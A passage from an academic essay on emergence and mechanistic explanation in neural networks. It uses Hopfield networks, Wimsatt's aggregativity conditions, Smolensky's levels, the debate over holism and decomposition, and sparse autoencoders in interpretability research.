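3. **Regrouping.** The property stays the same if someone divides the system and puts it back together in different groups.
4. **No interaction.** The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

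A property is emergent if it fails at least one of the four conditions. Mass meets all four and is the only true aggregate among Wimsatt's main examples. Volume fails the condition on interaction, since salt and water take up less room in solution than apart. The stability of a pile of rocks is also emergent, because it depends heavily on how the rocks are stacked.

Aggregates need not be sums, so Lewes's contrast is too narrow. If three ideal amplifiers in a chain multiply a signal by 2, 3 and 5, the chain multiplies it by 30 whatever their order, and Wimsatt counts this total gain as an aggregate. However, the order is irrelevant only while the amplifiers stay in a chain. If two work side by side and the third amplifies the sum of their outputs, the total gain depends on which two are paired. Pairing 2 and 3 gives (2 + 3) × 5, or 25, while pairing 2 and 5 gives (2 + 5) × 3, or 21. Wimsatt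 warns that many properties look like aggregates only because people have held the organisation fixed without noticing.

Emergent properties can still be explained. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor will oscillate when connected in a suitable circuit with a voltage source, although none of them does so alone. The frequency can be derived from the properties of the parts using electrical theory. Wimsatt considers the oscillation emergent and this explanation of it reductionist.

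An engineer can study each part of such a circuit separately before assembling it. Wimsatt borrows the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between these composed systems and evolved ones, whose parts have developed together and may not be clearly separable. A trained network resembles an evolved system in this respect, because its weights all changed together during training.

### Testing three properties of networks

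The eight-unit network has 28 connections, whose weights add up to −1.5. If the connections are the parts, this total is an aggregate. Swapping weights between connections doesn't change the total, removing a connection changes only the total's value, the weights can be added in any grouping, and no weight alters what another contributes. You can also learn almost nothing about what the network does from the total.

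Content-addressable recall, the ability to recover a whole memory from part of it, fails all four conditions. For swapping, exchange the weight between units 1 and 2, which is 1/8, with the weight between units 1 and 8, which is −3/8. In state A, the input to unit 1 was 5/8. Now it is

$$\frac{-3+1-1-1+1+1-1}{8} = -\frac{3}{8}$$

Unit 1 therefore switches off, and A is no longer stable. B becomes unstable in the same way, but C remains stable. The total weight is still −1.5.

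For scaling, suppose we keep only units 1 and 2 and the connection between them. The connection's positive weight pushes the two units into the same state, so the network can no longer hold its part of C, in which they differ. It also cannot distinguish A from B, because both units are on in each.

For regrouping, suppose we cut every connection between units 1–4 and units 5–8. Each half can still hold its own part of every memory, but the network can now also rest in a pattern that combines the first half of A with the second half of B, (++++++−−). In the intact network, unit 3 would receive an input of −3/8 in this pattern and switch off.

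The units also interact. Starting from the false memory, reversing either unit 1 or unit 8 alone raises the energy by 0.25. Reversing both lowers it by 1 and restores A, whereas it would rise by 0.5 if the separate effects added up.

The results depend on what counts as a part. If a part is a unit together with all its connections, two parts can change places without affecting recall. Wimsatt stresses that a property may be an aggregate under one division of the system but not under another.

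Graceful degradation, the gradual loss of performance as parts fail, shows how much the choice of parts matters. In the rose network, each lost sight unit removes a quarter of the response, whichever unit it is. The strength of the response is therefore an aggregate if the parts are sight units with their connections, even though people often cite graceful degradation as a typical emergent property of networks. It is not an aggregate if the parts are single connections, because swapping a weight of 0.25 with one of −0.25 among the connections into a smell unit reduces that unit's response to zero.

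Rumelhart and McClelland say that emergent properties occur whenever parts interact nonlinearly. The rose network qualifies this remark, because its organisation matters even though the network is purely linear.

In a large nonlinear network, degradation can instead be graceful because neurons compensate for one another. The six neurons that make Llama write "an essential" do this, so the robustness of that output fails the condition on interaction.

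### New causal powers

A diamond can scratch glass but a carbon atom cannot, so in one sense the diamond has a causal power that its parts lack. But the atoms do have this power when they form a diamond. Strong emergence is the more ambitious idea that a whole has causal powers that its parts, their arrangement and their interactions do not account for.

Emergence is part of a wider debate about whether higher-level things are real in their own right. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, describes these things as dependent on lower-level physical configurations but partly autonomous from them, both in their existence and in what they cause. Neither Wimsatt's kind of emergence nor Rumelhart and McClelland's requires such autonomy.

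If the behaviour of the eight-unit network were strongly emergent, unit 8 might, for example, sometimes switch on despite a negative input because of what the overall pattern resembled. But a computer that runs the network only applies the rule for updating single units. If the whole had an additional influence, the arithmetic would give the wrong prediction. The same reasoning applies to a language model, however surprising its output.

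It doesn't settle whether strong emergence occurs anywhere else. Consciousness is the usual candidate, and McClelland mentions the view that science will never understand exactly how it arises. He leans towards treating consciousness like other emergent properties, though we may never explain all its details. Mark Bedau's "weak emergence" doesn't involve new powers either. It concerns whether a property can be derived without simulation.

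### Smolensky's two levels

Patterns might obey laws of their own even without new powers. Smolensky (1988) asks how exact such laws can be. He distinguishes conscious rule-following, such as a beginner's use of memorised instructions, from intuitive processing, such as a fluent speaker's use of grammar. He calls the level of consciously used concepts the conceptual level, and the level of units and connections the subconceptual level. Concepts are distributed patterns over these units.

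Smolensky holds that only the subconceptual level allows a complete, formal and precise description of intuitive processing. A description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately right. An exact prediction must therefore start from the units. It need not go any lower, because the equations for the units are already exact, whatever hardware carries them out. This claim is about manageable descriptions, since Smolensky accepts that an exact account in terms of patterns might exist in principle but be too unwieldy to use.

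Smolensky wants a theory of units to explain why the rules and symbols of conventional psychology work as approximations and where they fail, as quantum mechanics does for classical mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a thrown ball extremely well but fails inside an atom, and quantum mechanics explains both facts.

For example, a network that Riley and Smolensky designed in 1984 answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each of the other units represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. The units update hundreds of times, and their small changes gradually settle one part of the answer after another, in essentially the same order as a conventional rule-based program would work them out.

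If the question is well posed and the network has unlimited time, it always finds the correct answer, as if it contained Ohm's law. But if the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if this violates Ohm's law. Describing the network as containing Ohm's law is therefore accurate only under some conditions, and we can use the theory of the units to identify them.

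Rumelhart and McClelland think it is misleading to compare networks to machine code and psychological theories to a program in a high-level language, as many people who preferred higher-level theories did. A high-level program and its machine code match exactly only because someone wrote the high-level program first and translated it. A program written directly in machine code may have no exact high-level counterpart, and they expect the same of the brain.

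In a commentary published with Smolensky's paper, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine question whether a symbolic theory can be approximately true. Such a theory explains behaviour in terms of structured symbols and operations on them. If the network contains neither, the theory may match the network's inputs to its outputs, but its explanation of the match is "fantasy". If the network does contain them, it merely implements the symbolic theory, and the two approaches do not conflict.

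Smolensky replies that this overlooks a third possibility. If the laws of the units imply that certain higher-level laws approximately hold in certain circumstances, then the higher-level laws really explain what happens in those circumstances, to that degree of approximation. For example, Newton's theory assumes perfectly rigid bodies, which do not exist according to modern physics, but its explanations are still indispensable.

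The circuit network gives this reply some support, because the symbolic account gets the order of the intermediate steps right as well as the final answer. But the designers built the circuit laws into the connections, so it is not very surprising that the network behaves as if it followed them. For a trained network, someone would have to show that the approximation holds.

Stich suggested in another commentary that symbolic theories might instead resemble the theory of caloric, the fluid that physicists once thought heat was. Smolensky replied that the laws of thermodynamics still held after physicists abandoned caloric, and that the theory of molecular motion explained them. The two views are closer than they seem, since laws can still hold even if the things they originally described do not exist.

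Smolensky also lists idealisations that make symbolic descriptions more accurate, including very large numbers of units, unlimited time and stored patterns that don't overlap. Avoiding overlap is not enough by itself. The eight-unit network's memories don't overlap, but the rule "it recovers the nearest memory" can still fail after a single error. The rule was much more reliable in Hopfield's simulations, which had more units for each memory.

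### Rules and categories as emergents

McClelland applies the idea of emergence to many of the concepts of cognitive science, including categories, grammatical rules, dictionary-like entries for words, and stages of childhood development. This follows Hopfield's treatment of a memory as a state of the whole network. McClelland regards networks with one unit per familiar item as only "proto-emergent", because they still store each item in a particular place.

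Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues did the same for knowledge about rooms. They asked people to describe rooms using 40 features and set a network's connections according to which features tended to occur together. No unit stood for "kitchen" or "bathroom". Given a ceiling and an oven, the network settled into a pattern that included a coffee cup but no fireplace. Its stable patterns matched typical rooms, but it could also accommodate unusual ones. For example, a sofa fitted into a bedroom better than into a kitchen.

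The past tense of English verbs has been more controversial. In one theory, people add "-ed" by rule and memorise exceptions such as "kept" and "said". McClelland argues that these two are only slightly shortened versions of the regular forms. He thinks people find them easier because they are nearly regular and because they resemble other exceptions, as "kept" resembles "slept". A single network can use both kinds of similarity. Steven Pinker and others maintain that regular and irregular verbs depend on separate mechanisms.

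McClelland's examples of emergence also include bubbles, mountains, cities and galaxies. Almost everything meets Wimsatt's conditions for emergence, so we learn very little from calling grammar emergent. The substantial claim is that rules describe behaviour only approximately, and we can test it on intermediate cases such as "kept".

A property can be called emergent even if no one understands how it arises. McClelland notes that a modeller can specify the starting weights, the learning rule and every training example and still not fully understand the patterns that result.

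### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers who study language models often use "emergent" differently. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

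Part of the suddenness can come from how researchers score the answers. If a three-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, and the model gets each digit right independently with probability $p$, its score is $p^3$. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%, a much less abrupt rise. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that some of the reported jumps become gradual with more continuous measures, although other researchers have questioned how general this result is.

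*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that neither side of this dispute is discussing emergence as other sciences understand it. It says that most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) equate emergence with a sudden jump, which it considers neither necessary nor sufficient. A computer program may fail completely until the programmer adds its last loop and then work perfectly, without anything having emerged.

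What they require is a simpler description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Describing a fluid molecule by molecule takes a position and a momentum for each one. Fluid dynamics replaces these with a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, and predicts the flow without them. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, of which a system should show at least some:

- a new internal organisation as the number of parts grows;
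- a rapid change of organisation, like the freezing of water;
- compressed internal representations that the system itself uses;
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- the use of abilities from one task to solve different ones.

They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as fluids, complex behaviour arises from many simple, nearly identical parts. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and language models, learning or evolution adjusts each part individually and draws on a complex environment. These systems may also have a simpler description, but showing that they do requires finding it inside the network, not just measuring performance on a test.

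One of their candidates is a language model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But they cite another study that described this representation as a large bag of heuristics, and they think there is only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose legal moves. They also quote researchers at Anthropic, who reported that an accurate account of a language model's mechanisms seemed to require an enormous causal graph even in simple contexts. If no simpler account is available, much of what language models do is not emergent in this sense.

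At one point Krakauer and colleagues say that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. Yet their examples include Hopfield's content-addressable memory, in which the modeller chooses the weights so that the network will recall certain patterns. Their argument is more consistent if emergence depends on whether a simpler description exists, rather than on whether anyone intended the result.

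Hopfield's network also shows how this definition differs from Wimsatt's. Suppose a network with a million units stores three memories by the same rule as the eight-unit one. Each unit is either on or off in each memory, so there are eight possible types of unit, and units of the same type are interchangeable. The number of units of each type that are on is enough to predict what the network will recall. If the units update in random order, these eight counts determine the exact probability of every change in the counts, so knowing the individual activations would not improve the prediction.

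In the eight-unit network, each combination of signs belongs to exactly one unit, so the eight counts are the eight activations. The network's recall depends on organisation and is emergent by Wimsatt's conditions, but the counts do not simplify its description. In the larger network, the eight counts replace a million numbers, which is the kind of simplification that Krakauer and colleagues require.

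## Whether a mechanistic explanation must give each part a job

Eight counts are enough to predict what a Hopfield network with a million units and three memories will recall, and the prediction doesn't assign any unit its own job. Philosophers disagree about whether an account like this can be a mechanistic explanation. Such an explanation shows how a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised account for what the system does. The heart is easy to explain this way because its muscle pushes blood forwards and its valves stop the blood from flowing back. A distributed network also has organised parts, but it is often hard to say what any one part does for the whole.

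### Dividing the work

The usual account of how scientists find mechanisms comes from Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993), which draws on the history of cell biology, genetics and neuroscience. The book describes two strategies. Decomposition divides a system into parts, or what it does into simpler tasks. Localization assigns particular tasks to particular parts. Bechtel and Richardson treat both as heuristics that often help and sometimes mislead.

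*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) uses the study of language to illustrate the usual course of such research. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. This is a simple localization because it assigns a whole activity to one part. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and placed them in different areas. In this more complex localization, signals pass from part to part in only one direction. Researchers often go on to discover feedback between the parts. Bechtel and Richardson call the result an integrated system, in which each part has its own task but also influences how the others perform theirs.

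Dividing a system into parts is a separate task from dividing its behaviour into steps, and either can go wrong. Someone who sawed a radio into small cubes would learn nothing about reception, because the cubes are not working parts. It is also possible to divide reception into sensible steps that the radio never carries out. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, describes localization as one way of checking both divisions at once. If each step happens in an identifiable part, the steps are real and the parts are working parts.

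The symmetry network passes this check, because each of its hidden units has a describable role. Such roles are harder to find in most distributed networks. Bechtel and Richardson discuss these in the book's chapter on interconnected networks, where they say that a network's behaviour depends mostly on how its components are organised, and that little of it can be traced to any single component. The chapter's last section is titled "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization". So in 1993 the two philosophers most closely associated with decomposition and localization already allowed that a mechanistic explanation might do without them.

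Zednik gives up localization in single units but keeps functional decomposition. He finds three operations in Elman's word-predicting network: identifying whether a noun is singular or plural, whether it is a subject or an object, and whether a verb needs an object. Each operation is spread over the hidden layer, so nobody can assign it to one unit. Zednik still counts all three as operations of a mechanism, because he thinks Elman's analysis shows that the network carries them out. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond Elman's evidence, which does not show that the network uses the information in its hidden patterns.

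### Nearly decomposable systems

Decomposition works best when the parts interact only weakly with one another. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic account of why this is so often the case. Simon describes a complex system as one whose many parts interact in complicated ways, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will find it hard to infer the properties of the whole. A person can therefore accept reduction in principle and be a "pragmatic holist" in practice. But many complex systems consist of subsystems whose parts interact much more strongly with one another than with anything outside. Simon calls these systems nearly decomposable.

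His example is heat in a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Every hour, each cubicle's temperature moves 40% of the way towards that of its neighbour in the same room, and 0.5% of the way towards that of each cubicle in the other room. The cubicles start at 30 and 10 degrees in the first room, and at 12 and 8 in the second. After three hours, the 20-degree difference within the first room has shrunk to about 0.14 degrees, while the difference between the two rooms' averages has fallen only from 10 degrees to 9.4.

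For the first few hours one can study each room as if the other did not exist. Over several days one can forget the cubicles and treat each room as a single thing with one temperature. The second simplification is exact in this example. If $D$ is the difference between the rooms' averages, then

$$D_{t+1} = 0.98\,D_t$$

however the heat is distributed among the cubicles.

The eight-unit memory network has no such structure. However we divide it into two groups of four, the strengths of a unit's connections, ignoring signs, add up to at most 5/8 within its own group and at least 4/8 to the other group. The ratio is therefore at most 5 to 4, compared with 40 to 1 in the building.

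Simon also gives a reason to expect nearly decomposable systems in nature. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger group, and so loses only a little work each time. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Evolution should favour systems with stable subassemblies for a similar reason.

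This reasoning does not carry over to back-propagation, which adjusts all the weights together and loses no progress if interrupted. Training can still produce a division of labour. Bechtel describes a 1991 experiment in which Jacobs, Jordan and Barto gave a system three separate networks, plus a fourth that selected which of them would respond to an input. The system had to either identify a letter or report its location. During training, a network without hidden units came to handle location, and one with hidden units came to handle identification. The researchers did not assign these tasks, but they had supplied separate networks that could divide them.

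### The holist argument

Some philosophers conclude from the failure of decomposition that many explanations in biology are not mechanistic at all. Their critics call them holists. Laid out step by step, the argument is:

1. A mechanistic explanation must divide a system into parts and assign operations to them.
2. Nobody can do this for a system whose parts depend heavily on context and on one another.
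3. Scientists nevertheless explain what some of these systems do.
4. So some scientific explanations are not mechanistic.

Silberstein and Chemero (2013) apply this argument to neuroscience in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*. They hold that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations of large neural systems violate both. Philosophers must then either broaden the idea of a mechanism to include these explanations or accept them as counterexamples.

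Burnston (2021), in *Getting over Atomism*, identifies three features of complex systems that holists usually cite: what a part does can change with events outside it, can depend on continual, precisely timed interactions with other parts, and can depend on the layout of the whole network. According to Burnston, the explanations Silberstein and Chemero have in mind, of phenomena such as cognitive capacities and schizophrenia, rely on this layout and on how activity develops over it.

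Burnston also reports a similar argument by Charles Rathkopf (2018), that in large interactive systems the global pattern of connections explains the behaviour, rather than the individual nodes. One measure of this pattern is the average distance between nodes, counted in links. If eight people stand in a ring, each in contact only with the two on either side, the average distance between two people is about 2.29 links. A new contact between two people on opposite sides lowers it to 1.96, while one between people two places apart lowers it only to 2.07. The difference comes from where the contact is added, not from anything about the people themselves. Measures of this kind help to explain how fast diseases spread.

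The example supports Rathkopf's claim that layout matters, but it does not show that local interactions are irrelevant. The distances affect an epidemic only because each person can infect a contact. If the links were telephone calls, we could not use the same distances to predict the spread of influenza.

Rathkopf, like Silberstein and Chemero, expects decomposition to work for systems with few parts or simple interactions. All three want a division of labour between the two kinds of explanation. The dispute is about systems with complex interactions.

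### Functions that depend on context

Burnston accepts that mechanistic explanation requires decomposition, but denies that complexity makes decomposition impossible. He thinks holists refute only an extreme version of decomposition, which he calls atomism. Atomists hold that one can specify a part's function with little reference to the surrounding system, and that explanations must start from these fixed functions and build up to the behaviour of the whole. If a part's function changes with context, atomism is false, but one may still be able to say what each part does in a given context.

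Burnston's alternative, contextualism, has two conditions. Researchers must be able to specify what a part is doing within a context, and the functions of different parts must vary in different ways as the context changes.

The visual brain area MT shows why he thinks this is necessary. Textbooks traditionally gave it the single job of representing motion. Later experiments found that it also represents depth, that 94% of its cells respond selectively to both, and that it can represent depth in a scene where nothing moves. Splitting MT into a motion part and a depth part would not give each part a single job, since mostly the same cells do both. Saying that MT "processes visual information" doesn't help either, because this is equally true of many other areas.

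If one group of cells has several functions, something must determine which function is in use. Burnston's main example is multiplexing, in which cells carry different signals depending on how their firing relates to a background rhythm. Suppose a cell fires equally often for light and for darkness, but at the peaks of the rhythm for darkness and in the troughs for light. Anything that receives both the cell's signal and the rhythm can then distinguish light from darkness by when the cell fires, though not by how often.

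In an experiment published by Canolty and colleagues in 2012, monkeys either reached for a target or used an electrode in the brain to move a computer cursor. The electrode was over cells that also took part in reaching, so the same cells contributed to both tasks. The relation between their firing and the background rhythm differed between the tasks and was repeatable within each task. Burnston concludes that the cells have a different function in each context, and that the experiment begins to explain how the brain switches between them.

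He also answers Rathkopf with a study that used measures of global layout. Watrous and colleagues asked people who had driven around a virtual town either which shops were close together or in what order they had visited them. Much the same network of brain areas was active for both questions, but the areas synchronised at 1–4 cycles per second for the question about space and at 7–10 for the question about time. The medial temporal lobe was the most central region in both cases. The researchers used this fact about the layout to propose that the region coordinates the rhythm while other areas reactivate particular memories, which is a decomposition.

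Burnston acknowledges that most of the studies he cites are correlational, though some experiments have intervened. When researchers disrupted the synchrony between two brain regions in rats, for example, the rats stored memories less well. A more important limitation for distributed representations is that the cases mostly assign jobs to areas or populations of very many cells. A holist about the network inside one of these areas could accept every such assignment and still deny that the individual cells have jobs.

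Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love raise another objection. If a part's function depends on its surroundings, then the mechanism that explains it must include those surroundings, but their behaviour may depend on something earlier or further out, and so on without end. Burnston replies that whether this happens is an empirical question about each system. A brain may have natural stopping points, such as moments when the rhythm weakens and the cells become ready for a new task.

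### Explanations that describe change over time

Dynamical explanations describe how a system's state changes over time, usually with equations. Tim van Gelder, who had earlier defined distributed representation by superposition, argued in 1995 that such explanations do not divide a system into little agents with separate tasks. His example was James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A spindle turns with the engine and carries two hinged arms. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. A computer program might control the engine by measuring its speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction, but the governor has no such separate steps.

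Bechtel answers that the governor does have parts with separate tasks, but not the tasks a programmer would have thought of. The valve controls the steam, and the arms turn the engine's speed into an angle that the linkage can use. An explanation of the governor therefore has to connect a description of the engine, in terms of regulating speed, with a description of the parts, in terms of arms, angles and centrifugal force. Bechtel recommends the same approach to the brain, where tasks that seem obvious from the outside may not match what any component does.

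Like Burnston, Bechtel denies that strong interaction between parts rules out decomposition. The parts need only enough independence for someone to say what each one does. He cites Felleman and Van Essen's map of the macaque monkey's visual system, which has 32 areas and about 300 connections, roughly a third of those possible. Signals run both ways along most of the connections, yet different areas handle colour, shape and movement. Dynamical equations are useful for systems like this because the parts interact so much, and he sees no conflict in using them to study a mechanism.

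Zednik agrees that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, but he accepts that others do not. His example of one that does not is a model of two index fingers wagging from side to side. At low speeds people can keep them moving either symmetrically or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. At high speeds only the symmetrical pattern is stable. The model describes the difference in timing between the fingers, $\phi$, by the equation

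$$\dot{\phi} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

where $\phi$ is 0° for symmetrical and 180° for parallel motion, and $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. If a small disturbance $\varepsilon$ moves the fingers away from parallel motion, it changes at the rate $(a-4b)\varepsilon$. It therefore dies away only if $b/a$ is greater than 0.25. A disturbance to symmetrical motion changes at the rate $-(a+4b)\varepsilon$ and always dies away.

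The equation predicts the switch, and similar equations describe how animals walk and how two people coordinate their movements. But the equation contains nothing about muscles or nerves. Zednik classes it as a covering-law explanation, which derives an event from a general regularity and the starting conditions. Critics object that such a regularity only describes what happens, without showing why it holds or when it would fail.

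Zednik contrasts this with Randall Beer's 2003 study of a simulated agent that has 14 neurons and moves left and right under a falling object. An evolutionary algorithm had tuned the agent to catch circles and avoid diamonds, and the agent unexpectedly developed a habit of scanning from side to side before settling. Its movement continuously changes what it senses, which in turn changes its movement. Philosophers have often taken such mutual influence to make decomposition impossible, because neither influence ever acts alone.

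Beer nevertheless divided the system into the agent, with its neurons and body, and the environment. For every relative position of agent and object, he calculated the velocity the agent would eventually reach if its sensory input stayed fixed at that position. The input never stays fixed, but the calculation isolates the agent's side of the loop. Beer then plotted the agent's actual paths over the results. If the agent stays long enough in a region where the calculated velocity points the opposite way, it turns round. If it crosses the region quickly, it overshoots. Scanning is a sequence of these turns and overshoots. The analysis also supports interventions, since shrinking the central region makes the agent avoid objects more often.

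Beer then explained the agent's side of the loop in terms of its neurons. The summed contributions of four neurons nearly reproduced the behaviour of the whole, and a fifth seemed to play no significant part. Zednik concludes that continuous mutual influence does not by itself rule out a mechanistic explanation. He leaves open whether the method would work for much larger systems, which a case with 14 neurons cannot settle.

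### The holists' answer

Holists can reply that their opponents still use the word "mechanism" but have abandoned the idea. Silberstein (2021), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, presents a dilemma. If mechanistic explanation requires localization and decomposition, it fails for many complex biological systems. If it doesn't require them, it is no longer clear what distinguishes it from any other causal or dynamical explanation, and the claim that biology seeks mechanisms becomes trivial.

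The second half of the dilemma is a serious problem for Bechtel and Richardson's suggestion that a mechanism might need neither. It is a weaker objection to Burnston, who keeps decomposition as a requirement and agrees that dropping it would leave mechanists without a distinctive view. Silberstein replies to contextualists that their account of complex systems now resembles his own view, contextual emergence, on which the organisation of a whole system constrains what its parts can do and so makes new patterns of behaviour possible. For example, a fluid heated from below can form large rolling cells that persist despite disturbances to individual particles.

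In *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022), Burnston tries to show that a real disagreement remains. He imagines a board on which a ball falls through rows of pegs, with a lever that rearranges the pegs into corridors and clearings. Some clearings are hubs that connect to many others. After someone pulls the lever, the layout of the whole board strongly affects where a ball is likely to go. But the lever and its gears explain the new layout, and ordinary collisions explain each ball's path. Burnston argues that if scientists can find the equivalent of the lever in a brain, they can explain sensitivity to context mechanistically too.

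One of his examples is a study of mice that had to compare two stimuli separated by a delay, then lick to the left if they matched and to the right if they did not. Researchers temporarily disabled different brain areas at different moments. Disabling a motor area during either the first stimulus or the delay impaired performance, while disabling the orbitofrontal cortex did so only during the first stimulus. This suggests that the motor area takes part in the comparison rather than merely carrying out a decision made elsewhere.

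Burnston claims that it is always better to understand the lower-level organisation, and that nobody can fully explain such behaviour without it. The million-unit Hopfield network partly supports him, because only the storage rule explains why the eight counts are the right ones to keep. But that explanation refers to weights and types of unit, and gives no individual unit a job. One can therefore agree with Burnston that lower levels matter and still doubt that explaining a network always means finding out what each part is for.

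### When every part is known

Anyone who has an artificial network's weights already knows every unit and connection, and knows that each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function. This description gives each unit a function that does not depend on the rest of the system, as the atomist demands. But the description is the same for every unit in the layer, so it is no more informative than saying that MT processes visual information.

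Silberstein's worry about triviality is also much more pressing for neural networks than in biology. If a list of parts and interactions were enough, a file of weights would be a complete mechanistic explanation of any model, and interpretability research would be unnecessary. But someone could read all 14 weights of the symmetry network without noticing that they cancel for symmetrical rows, and an explanation of the network has to point this out. The requirement that a mechanism have working parts is therefore worth keeping, even if those parts turn out not to be units.

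Hüttemann and Love's regress is easy to stop in a layered network. The activations depend only on the weights and the input, so there is no wider context for an explanation to leave out. Researchers can also compare contexts exactly by running the same network on any two inputs and recording every difference.

Atomism fails in these networks much as it does in brains. No unit in the eight-unit network is always the weak point, but a single rule identifies the unit at risk from the starting error. This fits contextualism well, since the rule specifies both the units' roles and how they change. In Llama, how much the layer-14 neuron matters after "an" depends on five other neurons, but we can state what the six do together.

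Contextualism becomes less attractive the more contexts it needs. If every input needed its own division into parts, we would have a long list of separate explanations and no account of the network as a whole. Burnston considers a similar worry about a "hodgepodge of single cases" and replies that researchers have to discover how far each decomposition generalises. In artificial networks they can measure this, as Shilov and colleagues did by testing their groups of neurons on new text. So far, such small groups cover only a minority of contexts.

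### Complexity as an objection to interpretability

The same dispute now affects decisions about how to study AI. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the mechanisms inside trained networks. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that they should not do this from the bottom up, because neural networks are complex systems. This is close to the holists' premise that complex networks resist decomposition, but Hendrycks and Hiscott are much more concerned with whether a research strategy will succeed than with what counts as a mechanistic explanation.

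Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers can safely dismiss the charge of reductionism. A mechanism can contain smaller mechanisms. A biologist may treat the firing of a neuron as one simple step in a larger process, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both descriptions are equally mechanistic. Interpretability researchers therefore don't have to start with units, which often have no clear function, and can look for more abstract or distributed components instead.

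Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that each network has one true decomposition. The number of directions that sparse autoencoders find in activation patterns depends on how researchers set up the analysis. One analysis might yield a single direction for dogs, while another yields separate directions for terriers and spaniels. Williams and colleagues suggest that both sets could be legitimate, though many researchers see the variation as a sign that they have not yet found the correct set. The coarser set might be enough to explain why a model predicts that the animal will bark, while the finer one might be necessary to explain which breed it outputs. Williams and colleagues propose judging decompositions by how well each one supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

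This is a good answer to anyone who thinks mechanistic explanation has to start from the smallest parts, but a weaker answer to the worry about complexity. A network might have several legitimate decompositions at different levels without having a usable one for a particular behaviour. Moving to a higher level makes an enormous causal graph, like the one researchers at Anthropic reported, easier to handle only if the new description is much smaller and still accurate.

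The proposed standard at least makes the disagreement testable. Gao and colleagues met it by using their analysis of the bracket circuit to predict the model's failures on long lists. Further successes of this kind are compatible with the complexity objection, although the philosophy of mechanisms does not guarantee them for larger models.

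## Explaining by directions, subspaces and trajectories

If the working parts of a network are not its units, an explanation has to be in terms of something else. Researchers have proposed directions in activation space, subspaces of several dimensions, and the paths that activity follows over time. None of these is obvious from the weights, so each proposal includes a method for finding the structure it describes.

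### Patterns as sums of directions

A sparse autoencoder finds its directions by learning to copy a network's activation patterns. For a pattern $x$, it first computes a strength for every direction in its set, then adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, $f$ lists the strengths, and $\hat{x}$ is the copy. The function $\sigma$ never gives a negative number and gives zero for most directions. Training minimises

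$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the directions in use, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty matters because when a set has more directions than dimensions, many combinations of directions can produce exactly the same pattern.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough autoencoder finds a single correct set of directions, complete and impossible to break down further, as some researchers hoped. The team used eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 directions, on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved directions from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one's copy of the layer's activations improved. In the autoencoder with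 1,536 directions, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest autoencoder, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding directions of this kind usually improved the copy, so the smallest autoencoder's set of 768 was incomplete.

Larger sets are therefore more complete, but their directions can be less basic. Suppose the pattern for a blue square is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for blue and one for square. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, using both directions gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single direction halfway between them, used only for blue squares, gives a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, so the penalty favours the combined direction, and an autoencoder with enough spare directions will tend to learn it. For three colours and three shapes, it would learn nine directions, although six are enough.

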